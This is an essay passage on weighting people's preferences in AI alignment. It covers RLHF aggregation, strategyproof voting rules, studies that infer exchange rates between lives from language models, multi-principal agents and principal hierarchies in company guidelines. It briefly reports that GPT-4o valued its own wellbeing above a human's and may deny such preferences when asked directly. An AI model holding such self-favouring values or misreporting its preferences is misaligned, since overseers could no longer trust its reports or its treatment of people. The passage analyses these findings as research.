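Another approach is to learn each person's utility function separately, rescale the functions and average them. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) did this for rules about who gets a donated heart. They asked 26 people from academic communities to compare the results of possible policies, such as one that gained more years of life and one that had shorter transport distances. After about 40 questions per person, an algorithm estimated how much each person cared about each of six goals.

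Each person's weights on the goals added up to 1, and the averages were:

| Goal | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 0.37 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 0.28 |
| Share of patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 |
| Transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 |
| Transplants for socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 0.09 |
| Shorter transport distance | 0.04 |

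In a simulation using patient records from 2019, a policy trained on these weights scored 95% as high as one with perfect foresight, while the current American policy scored 66%. The trained policy gained about 10.1 years of life per donor, compared with 4.5 under the current policy, though hearts travelled further.

Making each person's weights add up to 1 has the same effect as range normalisation, because moving from the worst result on every goal to the best is then worth one unit to everyone. A patient who will die without a heart transplant would therefore count only as much as a lecturer with no personal stake.

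Zilberstein and colleagues also use a second scale, on which the squares of a person's weights add up to 1. The two scales represent the same preferences for any one person, but they can give different averages across people. Suppose one respondent cares only about years of life and another cares equally about all six goals. Years of life gets 58% of the total weight on the first scale but 41% on the second, because the second respondent's weights are about 2.4 times as large there.

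### Rules that don't reward lying

Annotators who know how a company uses their labels may try to influence the model by lying. In the earlier example with 60% and 40%, suppose A's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B. B's Borda score falls from 70% to 40% and C's rises to 50%, so A has the highest score with 60%. If the model always gives the answer with the highest reward, it will now give A instead of B.

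A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting her preferences. One such rule is random dictatorship, which draws a person at random for each question and gives the answer she would choose. Lying can't help her, because her report matters only when she is drawn. Her weight is her chance of being drawn, however strongly she feels. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this rule can lose almost all achievable welfare if a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose.

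They also show that RLHF is closer to this rule than it looks. Suppose people's utilities are weighted sums of an answer's features, and the mix of questions is the same in training and in use. If the model chooses between answers with the probabilities its reward predicts, without the sharpening in step 3, each person's average welfare is the same as if the model had copied a randomly chosen annotator on each question. The lie about C would then backfire, because C would beat B more often, and A's supporters prefer B to C.

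They compared these rules using real choices about allocating kidneys, distributing donated food, trolley problems and language models' answers. The data on language models came from 2,387 annotators. The plain utilitarian sum, RLHF and the strategyproof rule each left some of these annotators worse off than random answers would have. A floor prevented this but lowered average welfare, mainly because accommodating a few people's preferences made things worse for everyone else.

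In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about what was better but differed in how strongly they preferred it. In the trolley problems and the language-model data, people more often had opposite preferences. The strategyproof rule lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare in all four cases, so its worst case did not arise. But the study estimated how strongly each person felt from how consistently they chose, so some of the apparent differences in strength may be differences in care or attention.

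### Who gives the labels?

If RLHF works like drawing an annotator at random, a person's weight is her share of the labels. Someone who labels 5,000 pairs has 50 times the weight of someone who labels 100, and someone who labels none has no weight. The pool of annotators can be small. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers.

Suppose a country's population is half urban and half rural, but city dwellers provide 80% of the labels. The average rural person then has a quarter of the weight of the average city dweller. Engineers can correct this by counting every rural label four times, but they first have to decide which population the labels should represent, such as the model's users, a country's citizens, or everyone the model's answers affect. Reweighting can't recover the views of a group with no annotators.

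Weights can also differ between topics. If a company sends medical questions only to doctors, doctors have all the weight on medicine and perhaps very little on poetry. This works more like authority than like a welfare weight, and it makes sense for judging which answer is accurate, but less sense for deciding how much risk a patient should accept.

Annotators often follow written instructions about what makes an answer helpful or harmless, so their labels partly reflect the company's standards. An annotator may choose the answer that better follows the instructions even though she would rather receive the other one.

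### Should anyone add up preferences at all?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that AI systems should not aim to satisfy people's combined preferences, however those preferences are weighted. They point out that labels often measure something other than welfare. If most users say they would enjoy a model that can produce copyrighted stories, that is evidence about what they would enjoy, but it doesn't settle whether the model should produce them. If most annotators fail to recognise an antisemitic trope, the model will learn from their labels that the trope is harmless, and the people it targets will be harmed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto, and that developers could choose annotators from the people a harm would affect most.

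They also doubt that a common scale exists. Even one person may be unable to rank a career against a friendship, and comparing gains between people requires an ethical justification that utility theory doesn't supply. A single system that tried to maximise everyone's combined preferences would have to do an impossible calculation, and it would give enormous power to whoever built it.

They propose instead that the people affected negotiate standards for each role AI systems play. Self-driving cars would follow the rules of the road, for example, and assistants would avoid harming third parties. Where people can't agree and the effects on others are small, each person could use a system that follows their own standards.

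This is a good reason not to treat labels as measurements of welfare, but it doesn't remove the need for weights. A veto for copyright holders gives their objection more weight than any amount of enjoyment by readers. The result of a negotiation depends on who takes part and what each would get without a deal, as in bargaining theories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow standards that people would agree to hypothetically, but someone then has to judge how large a burden must be before each person could reasonably refuse it. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that the choice of annotators in RLHF already sets weights, so a developer who declines to choose weights will still be using some.

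A defender of negotiated standards can answer that people agree more easily on a few rules than on how to weigh one person's gains against another's. This is probably true of a rule against helping with violent threats, which almost everyone would accept. It is less true of a rule that assistants should be "careful" with medical questions, because annotators who accept the rule can still disagree about which answer follows it. They may disagree, for example, about a frank answer on drug doses that could help thousands of users and endanger a few.

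## What weights do language models put on different people?

Training on human feedback can give a language model weights that nobody at the company chose. Researchers infer these weights from the finished model's choices, much as an economist might infer an official's k from her decisions. They offer the model many pairs of outcomes that affect different people, record which ones it picks, and calculate how many members of one group it trades for one member of another. In this research, a model "prefers" the outcome it picks more often, whether or not it wants anything.

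### From forced choices to exchange rates

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 500 outcomes that ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. To compare groups of people, they also varied how many members of each group an outcome helped.

1. Describe two outcomes to the model and tell it to answer with only "A" or "B".
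2. Ask 20 times, 10 times with each outcome first, and record how often the model picks each one.
3. Give every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so that the formula below fits the recorded choices as closely as possible.
4. For each group, fit a curve U(N) = a × ln N + b to the utilities of helping N of its members.
5. Find the numbers of people at which two groups' curves are equally high. The ratio of these numbers is the exchange rate.

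The formula in step 3 is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is an S-shaped function much like the one in the Bradley–Terry model. If the gap between the two averages equals the square root beneath it, the model should pick x 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices between pairs left out of the fit, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random.

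The exchange rates between lives attracted the most attention. GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and one atheist life about as much as ten Christian lives. It ranked Nigerian lives highest, followed by Pakistani and Indian lives, with American lives last. Pirate Wires, a news outlet, reports that GPT-4o valued one Nigerian life about as much as 20 American lives. The model also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

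These ratios are not quite welfare weights, because step 4 uses a logarithm. Suppose the curve is ln N + 1 for one country and ln N − 1.3 for another. Saving one person in the first country has the same utility as saving ten in the second. But going from 100 people saved to 200 adds ln 2, or about 0.69, in either country, whereas a welfare weight of ten would make that increase worth ten times as much in the first. If the curves also have different slopes, the exchange rate depends on how many people are saved. If the first country's curve were 0.8 × ln N + 1, the rate would still be ten to one for a single life, but about four to one for a hundred.

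### Better outcomes or bigger news?

The prompt calls the two options "observations about the state of the world" and asks which implied state the model would prefer. A model could therefore compare them as news instead of choosing whom to save. Suppose it values all lives equally but expects 95 out of 100 American patients with some illness to survive, and only 50 out of 100 Nigerian patients. News that all 100 Americans survived would mean five more survivors than it expected, while the same news about the Nigerians would mean 50 more. The model would rank the Nigerian news higher, and someone who ignored its expectations could wrongly conclude that it gives a Nigerian life ten times the weight of an American one.

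One critic re-ran the published code on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to test this. In one comparison, GPT-4o-mini chose $30 for itself over saving one person from a terminal illness 68% of the time, with the explanation that the money was a tangible benefit. When the options were swapped, it almost always chose to save the person. After the critic rewrote the options to state who would die under each, GPT-4o-mini chose to save the person more than 99.9% of the time in either order. Both models' preferences between nationalities and religions also became much weaker, but did not disappear.

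One of the paper's authors replied that the longer wording describes different states of the world, so the utilities should differ. He also could not reproduce the $30 result, and said that adding only the words "who would otherwise die" had barely changed the ratios. These tests were informal, and the two sides disagreed about which wording had produced the published figures. But his reply concedes that the utilities reflect everything an option implies about the world, so it is hard to call the ratios the value of a life. Mazeika and colleagues list a related limitation, which is that their prompts set no common starting point. A model that believed cancer had already been cured might therefore put little value on a cure.

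### What if the model has no preference?

The model must answer "A" or "B" even when it is indifferent. GPT-4o picked whichever option came first when the choice was between $3,000 and a car. It picked the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models use "always pick A" or "always pick B" to express indifference. Averaging over both orders counts such answers as a 50–50 split, which made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

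This is good evidence that order effects do not make the choices meaningless. It doesn't show how a model would answer if it could say "neither" or "they count equally". Researchers who study models' cultural preferences have found that including a neutral option in a rating scale can greatly change the results.

Forced choice alone can't easily explain a ratio of ten, though. A model that valued all lives equally and merely broke ties in favour of Japan would pick one Japanese life over one American life, but it would switch when offered two American lives instead. To get a ratio of ten, the model has to keep picking the smaller number of people. Either news value or an unequal weight could explain this pattern.

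### Do the ratios stay the same in other tasks?

Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into several languages, changed the phrasing and labels, and placed questions after long records of programming work. The utilities from these versions correlated strongly with the originals. But the ratios between countries can change a lot even when the correlation across hundreds of outcomes is high. Consistently large gaps, such as the one between an asteroid strike and a free kayak, can keep the correlation high while the much smaller gaps between nationalities shrink or reverse.

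In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes, either with no surrounding task or as part of a relevant writing task (a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script). The models could reason before answering. The 50 outcomes included preventing one death in each of seven world regions, receiving or owing money, and changes to the AI itself.

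| Model | Outcomes whose rank changed significantly between some pair of contexts | Median shift in exchange rates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.69 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.15 times |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 2.33 times |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 times |

The last column compares the largest and smallest exchange rates for the same pair of outcomes across the five contexts. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

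Trhlik and colleagues define an exchange rate differently from Mazeika and colleagues. They set the utility of "no change" to zero and divide one outcome's utility by another's. If preventing a death scores 2 in one context and 3 in another, while receiving $1 million scores 1 in both, the rate is 1.5 times as high in the second context. So we can't use their figures to work out how far the ten-to-one ratio for lives would move. Random error also exaggerates the difference between the largest and smallest of five estimates, especially when the utility in the denominator is close to zero.

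The evidence that context changes the rankings is stronger, because Trhlik and colleagues tested those changes for statistical significance. In a separate experiment on ranking countries by traits such as culture and democracy, they found that changing the task had more effect on Llama 3.3 70B than rewording the prompt or changing how randomly the model chose its words.

The broad order of outcomes was similar across contexts. The rankings from any two contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, so models that put saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it, mostly did so whatever they were writing. The order within the human-life category was less stable for some models. For Qwen, the correlation between the two least similar contexts was only 0.42, though for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 0.96. It is therefore much safer to claim that a model values human lives above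 money than that it values a life in one region ten times as much as a life in another.

### Newer models and human comparisons

Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* applied a similar method to newer models and compared people by race and sex. Such results depend on whether models can reason before answering. A *Utility Engineering* co-author has said that letting models reason brings their exchange rates much closer to one. Some readers took this to mean that the effect disappears, but the claim was only that it shrinks. The models in Trhlik and colleagues' main experiments reasoned before answering, and their rankings still changed with the task.

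The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers models from 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. It tests which of two people a model cares about more, trusts more or would rather work for, and which of two countries it would rather see gain influence. The scores use the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds that the model picks the higher-ranked name. The odds measure how consistently the model picks that name, not a willingness to trade ten lives for one. A model could trust one country's government far more than another's and still value the lives of both countries' citizens equally.

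The dashboard also drops refusals before it calculates the scores, although refusals are part of how a model treats people. A model that refuses 90% of the questions about a pair and picks the same name in the rest can get the same score for that pair as a model that never refuses.

A model's answers can be judged by whether they treat people equally or by how closely they match human judgements. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* compares the answers of 19 models with those from the Moral Machine experiment, which collected over 40 million human judgements about whom a self-driving car should spare. The dilemmas vary the number of potential victims, their age, gender, fitness and social status, and whether they are people or animals. A model that matched these judgements would copy human prejudices along with human values. For example, people in the experiment tended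 to spare those of higher social status, but few ethicists would recommend giving their welfare more weight.

### When a model divides money

How a model divides money can also reveal its weights. In *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024) had versions of ChatGPT play standard economic games and compared their choices with those of tens of thousands of people. When the chatbots differed from typical human behaviour, they tended to be more generous and cooperative. They acted roughly as if they were maximising the average of their own payoff and their partner's.

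That rule is impartial but not averse to inequality. Suppose a player has $100 and can give any amount to a partner. If every dollar arrives in full, every split averages $50 each, so the rule doesn't favour an equal one. Under the rule, the player keeps everything if only 50 cents of each dollar arrives, and gives everything away if the partner receives two dollars for each dollar given. In the terms economists use for policy, this is an η of 0.

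These games also make the model one of the parties, though it has no use for the money. To see how it would act as a social planner, researchers could ask it Okun's leaky-bucket question about two strangers, one with twice the other's income. If the model accepted a leak of at most 20%, its η would be about 0.3, well below the range that the British review gave as plausible. Researchers could also ask people the same question and compare the answers.

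### Retraining a model on a simulated assembly

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's preferences. They had Llama 3.3 70B play American citizens, with ages, jobs, incomes and other details from census data, and assigned each one to the Democratic or Republican party. Six simulated citizens voted on each question. They then trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 questions to pick each outcome with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

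The smaller model's answers matched the assembly's majority on 73.2% of the test questions before training and 90.6% afterwards. (In the first version of the paper, which describes an assembly that also held discussions, the figures were 41.7% and 79.6%.) The model's positions on American policies also moved away from the cluster that most models formed.

The training clearly changed the model's answers to questions of this kind. But the test questions came from the same pool of 373 outcomes as the training questions, so the test mainly measured whether the model could handle new pairings of those outcomes. Higher agreement with the assembly also doesn't show whether the exchange rates between lives moved closer to one, since an assembly of Americans, real or simulated, might well favour Americans.

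The choice of assembly also affects how much weight different people get. Giving each of two parties half the seats leaves out independents, and six votes per question are too few to represent small minorities. Vote shares also don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another, a limitation they share with ordinary human feedback.

### Would the same weights appear in a real decision?

A model's stated preferences are somewhat connected to its other answers. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. After the retraining, Llama 3.1 8B did so 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%. But these are still only answers to questions, and choosing a painting involves no trade-off between people.

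A more direct test would give a model a realistic job, such as dividing an aid organisation's $1 million between a Japanese clinic and an American one. Researchers could swap the countries' names and vary what each clinic spends to save a life. If the model kept funding the Japanese clinic until saving a life there cost ten times as much as at the American one, the ten-to-one ratio from the forced choices would hold in this job too. If it funded whichever clinic saved more lives per dollar, the ratio would be a poor guide to its behaviour in this job.

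The result would probably depend on the instructions. An assistant that has to maximise lives saved and show its calculations has less room to favour one nationality than an assistant asked only which of two appeals is more compelling.

Even an exchange rate very close to one could matter in a system that makes many decisions. Suppose an assistant awards 1,000 grants, each time choosing between two equally needy applicants, one from group A and one from group B. If it always breaks ties in favour of group A, that group gets all 1,000 grants, even though the assistant would have chosen any applicant from group B who was slightly needier.

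## How should an AI system weigh principals who disagree?

An AI system that hands out grants needs weights for the applicants. If several people own it, it also needs weights for its owners, who may disagree about facts as well as about what they want. A couple might share a household robot, or a team an office assistant. Under Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, such an agent should maximise a fixed weighted sum of its principals' utilities, but the theorem assumes that they agree on probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) showed that when they don't, all of them can expect to do better if the weights change with what the agent observes.

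### Weights that settle a bet

In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to sharing.

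A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. Let r be Alice's share of the total weight. Giving her the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and sharing scores 20. The cake's colour doesn't affect these scores, so the robot treats a red cake and a green one alike.

| Alice's share of the weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
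| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Cuts it in half | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |
| Depends on the colour | Gives it to whoever was right | 27 | 27 |

At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two of the choices tie and the robot could choose between them based on the colour, but one principal would still expect at most 20.

To find weights that work, we can go back to the moment before the cake arrives. The best policy then maximises a weighted sum of Alice's expected utility, calculated from her forecast, and Bob's, calculated from his. Each expected utility is a sum over the two colours, so the total splits into a part for red and a part for green, and the robot can maximise each part separately. In the part for red, Alice's utility is multiplied by her starting weight and by 0.9, and Bob's by his starting weight and by 0.1. In general,

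new weight = old weight × the probability the principal gave to what the agent then observed.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 9 to 1. Alice now has 90% of the weight, which is above 2/3, so she gets the cake. If each had been only 60% sure, the weights would have become 3 to 2 and the robot would have cut the cake in half. Both would want this, because the bet would have been worth only 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each.

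When principals share the same beliefs, every weight changes by the same factor, so the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights. The rule doesn't determine what the starting weights should be. Alice's weight changed only because she won a bet. The robot hasn't learned that cake does her more good or that she has a stronger claim to it, so her new weight is neither a conversion rate nor an ethical priority.

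Over time, these bets can shift a great deal of influence. Suppose Alice gives each of ten independent events a 60% chance, Bob gives each a 50% chance, and all ten happen. Her weight grows about sixfold compared with his. After 40 such events it has grown about 1,500-fold, enough to outweigh 999 people who started with the same weight as she did and all agreed with Bob. A principal who gave zero probability to something that then happened would permanently lose all her weight.

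*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of this work, gives a reason for such an arrangement. If two countries can't agree on how a shared AI system should behave, they may each build their own and race to finish first, leaving less time for safety. They have more reason to share a system if each expects 27 from its policy than if each expects 20.

### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

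Alice and Bob both prefer the bet only because at least one of them is wrong about the cake. On the example's utility scales, the bet gives them a total of 30 whatever the cake's colour, while sharing gives them 40. If those scales are comparable, the robot is certain to do less good by following their unanimous wish.

Philippe Mongin called agreement of this kind spurious unanimity. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, recounts his argument and a later one by Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler, who used the example of two gentlemen considering a duel. Suppose each man values winning at 1, not fighting at 0.8 and losing at 0, and each is 90% sure that he would win, so both prefer to fight. But they can't both have a 90% chance of winning, and no single estimate of the odds would make fighting worthwhile for both.

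Mongin proved in 1995 that if a group and all its members maximise expected utility, and the members differ in both their beliefs and their utilities, the Pareto condition forces the group to adopt one member's preferences. Critch and Russell's robot avoids this result because it doesn't have a single utility function of the usual kind. It values giving cake to Alice more when the cake is red, although Alice doesn't.

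Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler weakened the Pareto condition instead. In their version, unanimous preferences bind the group only if everyone agrees on how likely each option is to lead to each outcome. Under this weaker condition, the group must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities, using a weighted combination of their probabilities. Alice and Bob's shared preference for the cake bet no longer binds the robot, because they disagree about who will probably get the cake.

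Brandl fixes both sets of weights by adding conditions, including a version of Dhillon and Mertens's condition on redundant options. The group then adds up utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as in relative utilitarianism, and takes a plain average of its members' probabilities. For Alice and Bob, the average chance of a red cake is 50%. Half a cake is worth 2/3 to each of them on the new scale. Sharing therefore scores 4/3 and giving either of them the whole cake scores 1, so the robot shares the cake whatever its colour.

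If we drop Brandl's condition that everyone must be treated alike, each member can have one weight for her beliefs and a different one for her utility. This would suit an agent that works for a doctor and a patient. The agent could give the doctor's forecasts about a treatment ten times as much weight as the patient's, and give the patient's wishes about the result far more weight than the doctor's. Critch and Russell's rule doesn't keep the two weights separate, because a principal who predicts well also gains weight for her wishes.

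Belief averaging also rewards good predictions, but only with more influence over later forecasts. If an agent starts with the average of two forecasts and updates it by Bayes' rule, it gives more weight to the principal who assigned a higher probability to what happened. After a red cake, the agent would trust Alice nine times as much as Bob on the next related question, but Bob's interest in getting some cake would count as much as before.

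Critch and Russell's policy is also vulnerable once the bet is over. Bob expected 27, but the cake was red and he will now get nothing, so he has every reason to switch the robot off if he can. Critch and Russell acknowledge this by saying that making the bets explicit could help negotiations as long as the principals remain willing to honour the contract afterwards. An agent that runs for years could also reduce a principal's weight almost to zero and then ignore her on questions that had nothing to do with the original bets. This weakens a defender's comparison with fire insurance, where customers don't get their premiums back if there is no fire, because those customers lose only a small amount that they knew in advance.

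I don't expect one rule to suit every case. If the agent has to persuade two rival parties to share it, their expectations beforehand matter, and the bets help persuade them. If it is meant to do as much good as possible for people who can't leave, such as citizens, it is hard to justify a policy that is certain to give them less in total just because they were overconfident.

### What principals gain by misleading a helpful agent

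Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs. Without this assumption, Alice could gain by hiding how sure she is. Suppose the starting weights are equal and she says she thinks red and green are equally likely. If the cake is red, the weights become 0.5 to 0.1 and she still gets all of it. If it is green, they become 0.5 to 0.9, which leaves her with 36% of the weight, just enough for the robot to cut the cake in half. She now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. Bob expects only 18, less than if they had agreed to share.

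People can also mislead an agent about their wishes. In an assistance game, a robot helps one person and learns what she wants by watching her. Both want the same result, so she has no reason to mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies robots that help several people. The robot tries to maximise the sum of their rewards, but each person wants to maximise only her own.

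Suppose a robot learns how warm to keep a shared flat by averaging the temperatures that Ann and Ben choose. Ann likes 18 degrees and Ben likes 22, so if both are honest the robot picks 20. Ben can get his way by setting the thermostat to

2 × 22 − 18 = 26 degrees,

because the average of 26 and 18 is 22. Ann can reply by setting it to 10, and the two can go on like this until they reach the ends of the dial. Fickinger and colleagues showed that a person can calculate the best lie quickly even in much more complicated tasks, when the robot uses a common family of learning methods that match the average features of everyone's demonstrations.

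They compare this with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments, partly by sending a great many messages and partly by making them extreme.

A cleverer rule for combining demonstrations won't solve the problem in general. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that for everyone to have a strategy that is best whatever the others do, the robot must pick its rule by lottery. Each rule in the lottery must either allow only two results or let one person alone choose from a set of options. The random dictatorship in the section on human feedback is one such lottery.

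To discourage lying, Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot learn from actions that matter to the people who perform them. If Ben has to live at 26 degrees for a month before the robot takes over, his lie makes him uncomfortable for that month. They prove that if rewards are whole numbers no higher than M, and each person cares more than M times as much about the results of her own demonstration as about what the robot does later, nobody can gain by lying under any rule.

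Weaker consequences also help keep voters honest, as a vote among three options shows. Suppose Ann values A at 0.5, B at 0.4 and C at 0.1, and the other two voters choose B and C. If she votes honestly for A, all three options tie, and a random draw is worth 1/3 to her. If she votes for B, it wins and she gets 0.4, about 0.07 more. Now suppose each voter also receives the option she votes for, and values it as much as the group's choice. By voting for B, Ann would lose 0.1 on her own option, which is more than she would gain from the group's choice, so she votes honestly. Across all preferences whose values add up to 1, this change reduces the share open to manipulation from a third to a ninth.

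The protection weakens when the agent acts for a long time, because its later behaviour then matters far more than any demonstration. In an earlier paper also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) let the robot choose when to hand over control and to whom. The robot learns more when people operate it for longer, but while in control they serve themselves rather than the group. This version also assumes that each person's rewards from all the options add up to 1. The designers of such an agent would therefore have decided how much each person's total counts before the agent learned how people rank and compare their options.

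### Ranking policies without a common scale

Even honest demonstrations don't give an agent a common scale for people's rewards. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, avoid needing one by using how high each person ranks a policy among all the policies the agent could follow. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. They describe each policy by how often the agent would be in each situation and take each action there, so the set of all policies forms a many-sided solid. A policy's rank for a person is the fraction of the solid's volume made up of policies that person likes no better.

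They can then use ordinary voting rules. The Borda count adds up everyone's ranks. Max-quantile picks the policy whose lowest rank from anyone is highest. Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that everyone ranks above at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the alternatives, however many people there are and however much they disagree.

For example, suppose a robot must divide its time between three noisy jobs, each of which disturbs a different person. If it divides its time equally, each person prefers this to any policy that spends more than a third of the time on the job that disturbs her. For each person, those policies make up (2/3)², or 44%, of the total. Any other division would spend more than a third of the time on at least one job, so no policy can rank higher for everyone. With 100 people and 100 jobs, the share is (99/100)⁹⁹, or about 37%.

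Alamdari and colleagues tested these rules in a simulation where an agent could inspect only one of five warehouses at a time. The people it served cared about different warehouses, and the researchers multiplied each person's penalties by a random number. They scored each person's result on a scale from her worst policy to her best. In the table, a Gini index of 0 means that everyone did equally well, and a higher geometric mean is better.

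| Rule | Gini index, 5 people | Geometric mean, 5 people | Gini index, 10 people | Geometric mean, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Help the worst-off first | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The rule that maximised the sum almost ignored one person. That is a fault in this simulation, because the multipliers were random and didn't represent anything. But if a person's penalties were ten times as high because a fire in her warehouse would kill ten times as many people, it would be a mistake to ignore the multiplier. The scoring would not detect this mistake, because it uses range normalisation, which removes such multipliers.

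Measuring volume brings back the problem that the result depends on how the options are listed. Suppose a robot divides its time between Ann's garden and Ben's garage. Max-quantile gives each of them half. Now suppose the robot can clean the garage in two ways, and Ben doesn't mind which. More of the possible policies now spend a lot of time on the garage, so a policy that gives Ann a share t of the time ranks above 1 − (1 − t)² of the alternatives for her and (1 − t)² for Ben. These are equal when t is about 0.29, so Ann loses about two fifths of her time because an engineer listed two ways to clean the garage instead of one.

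### Two fair agents that cannot agree

Instead of sharing one agent, people may send separate agents to negotiate, each trained by a different company. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when those agents follow different ideas of fairness. In the paper's simplest game, two agents each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first principal gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

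An agent that maximises the total chooses B, because 5 is more than 4. An agent that helps the worse-off principal chooses S, because 2 is more than 1. Tossing a coin that both agents can see gives the principals 3 and 1.5 on average, which has the highest Nash product. Each choice follows a respectable principle, but if one agent maximises the total and the other maximises the minimum, both principals get nothing. This can happen even if each agent is trying to be generous. For example, if the first principal's agent favours equality and the second's favours the total, each holds out for the result that is better for the other principal.

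Sharing a principle may not be enough either, because the agents also need the same scale. If one agent thinks the second principal's points are worth three times as much as the first's, it will score B at 7 and S at 8. Two agents that both maximise total welfare would then choose differently.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately, then had them play together. In games with only one obvious way to cooperate, such as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents usually cooperated. In games like the one above, they did slightly worse with partners that had learned the same idea of fairness, and much worse with partners that had learned a different one. In one game, agents mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

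The researchers then gave each agent a list of acceptable principles. When an agent saw its partner following a different principle on its list, it chose again from the list instead of punishing the partner. Agents with at least one principle in common learned to cooperate, but an agent willing to accept either the highest total or a more equal result always ended up with the equal one when its partner would accept nothing else. A company that knew this could build an agent that accepts only the company's preferred principle and let everyone else's agents adapt to it.

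These were small games in which each agent knew exactly what the other's principal would gain. Real negotiators don't know each other's gains and have reasons to hide their own, which would probably make agreement harder. But agents that can talk could discuss which principle to use before they start, as Stastny and colleagues suggest.

### Who gives the instructions, and who is affected?

All these methods begin with a list of principals. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that alignment is always a matter of degree and always relative to someone. He distinguishes "shareholders", who build, deploy, regulate, use or profit from a system, from "stakeholders", whom it affects. The two groups can overlap, but he thinks the most serious failures happen when they don't. For example, a predictive policing system may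 learn from arrest records, which reflect where the police have been as much as where crimes happened. The system then sends more officers to the same districts, whose residents have the least chance of correcting it.

LaCroix treats both groups as possible principals. This draws attention to people designers overlook, but it blurs the earlier distinction between authority and welfare. A resident's welfare may deserve full weight in decisions about patrols even if she has no right to tell the system where to send officers.

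AI companies' guidelines for how their models should behave are much more definite about whose instructions take priority than about how to weigh people's welfare. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec set out a chain of command, in which OpenAI's rules generally override those of developers who build products on the model, and developers' rules override users'. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, names three similar kinds of principal: Anthropic, the businesses it calls operators, and users. It generally gives them decreasing trust in that order, though the ranking is not strict. It also asks Claude to care about people who are not its principals. In a negotiation, for instance, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

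Ranking principals by authority can settle a conflict between their instructions without comparing anyone's gains. If a hotel chain tells its booking assistant to recommend only its own hotels, the assistant can comply without calculating whether the chain gains more than the customer loses. But if a customer asks for help writing a harsh, honest review that could ruin a small restaurant, the ranking isn't enough. The customer has the authority to ask, and no instruction from the business deploying the model forbids it. The model still has to judge how much the owner's livelihood matters compared with the customer's wish to complain and other diners' interest in knowing. Neither document specifies how much weight each interest should get. Both rely on rules for some cases and on the model's judgement for the rest.

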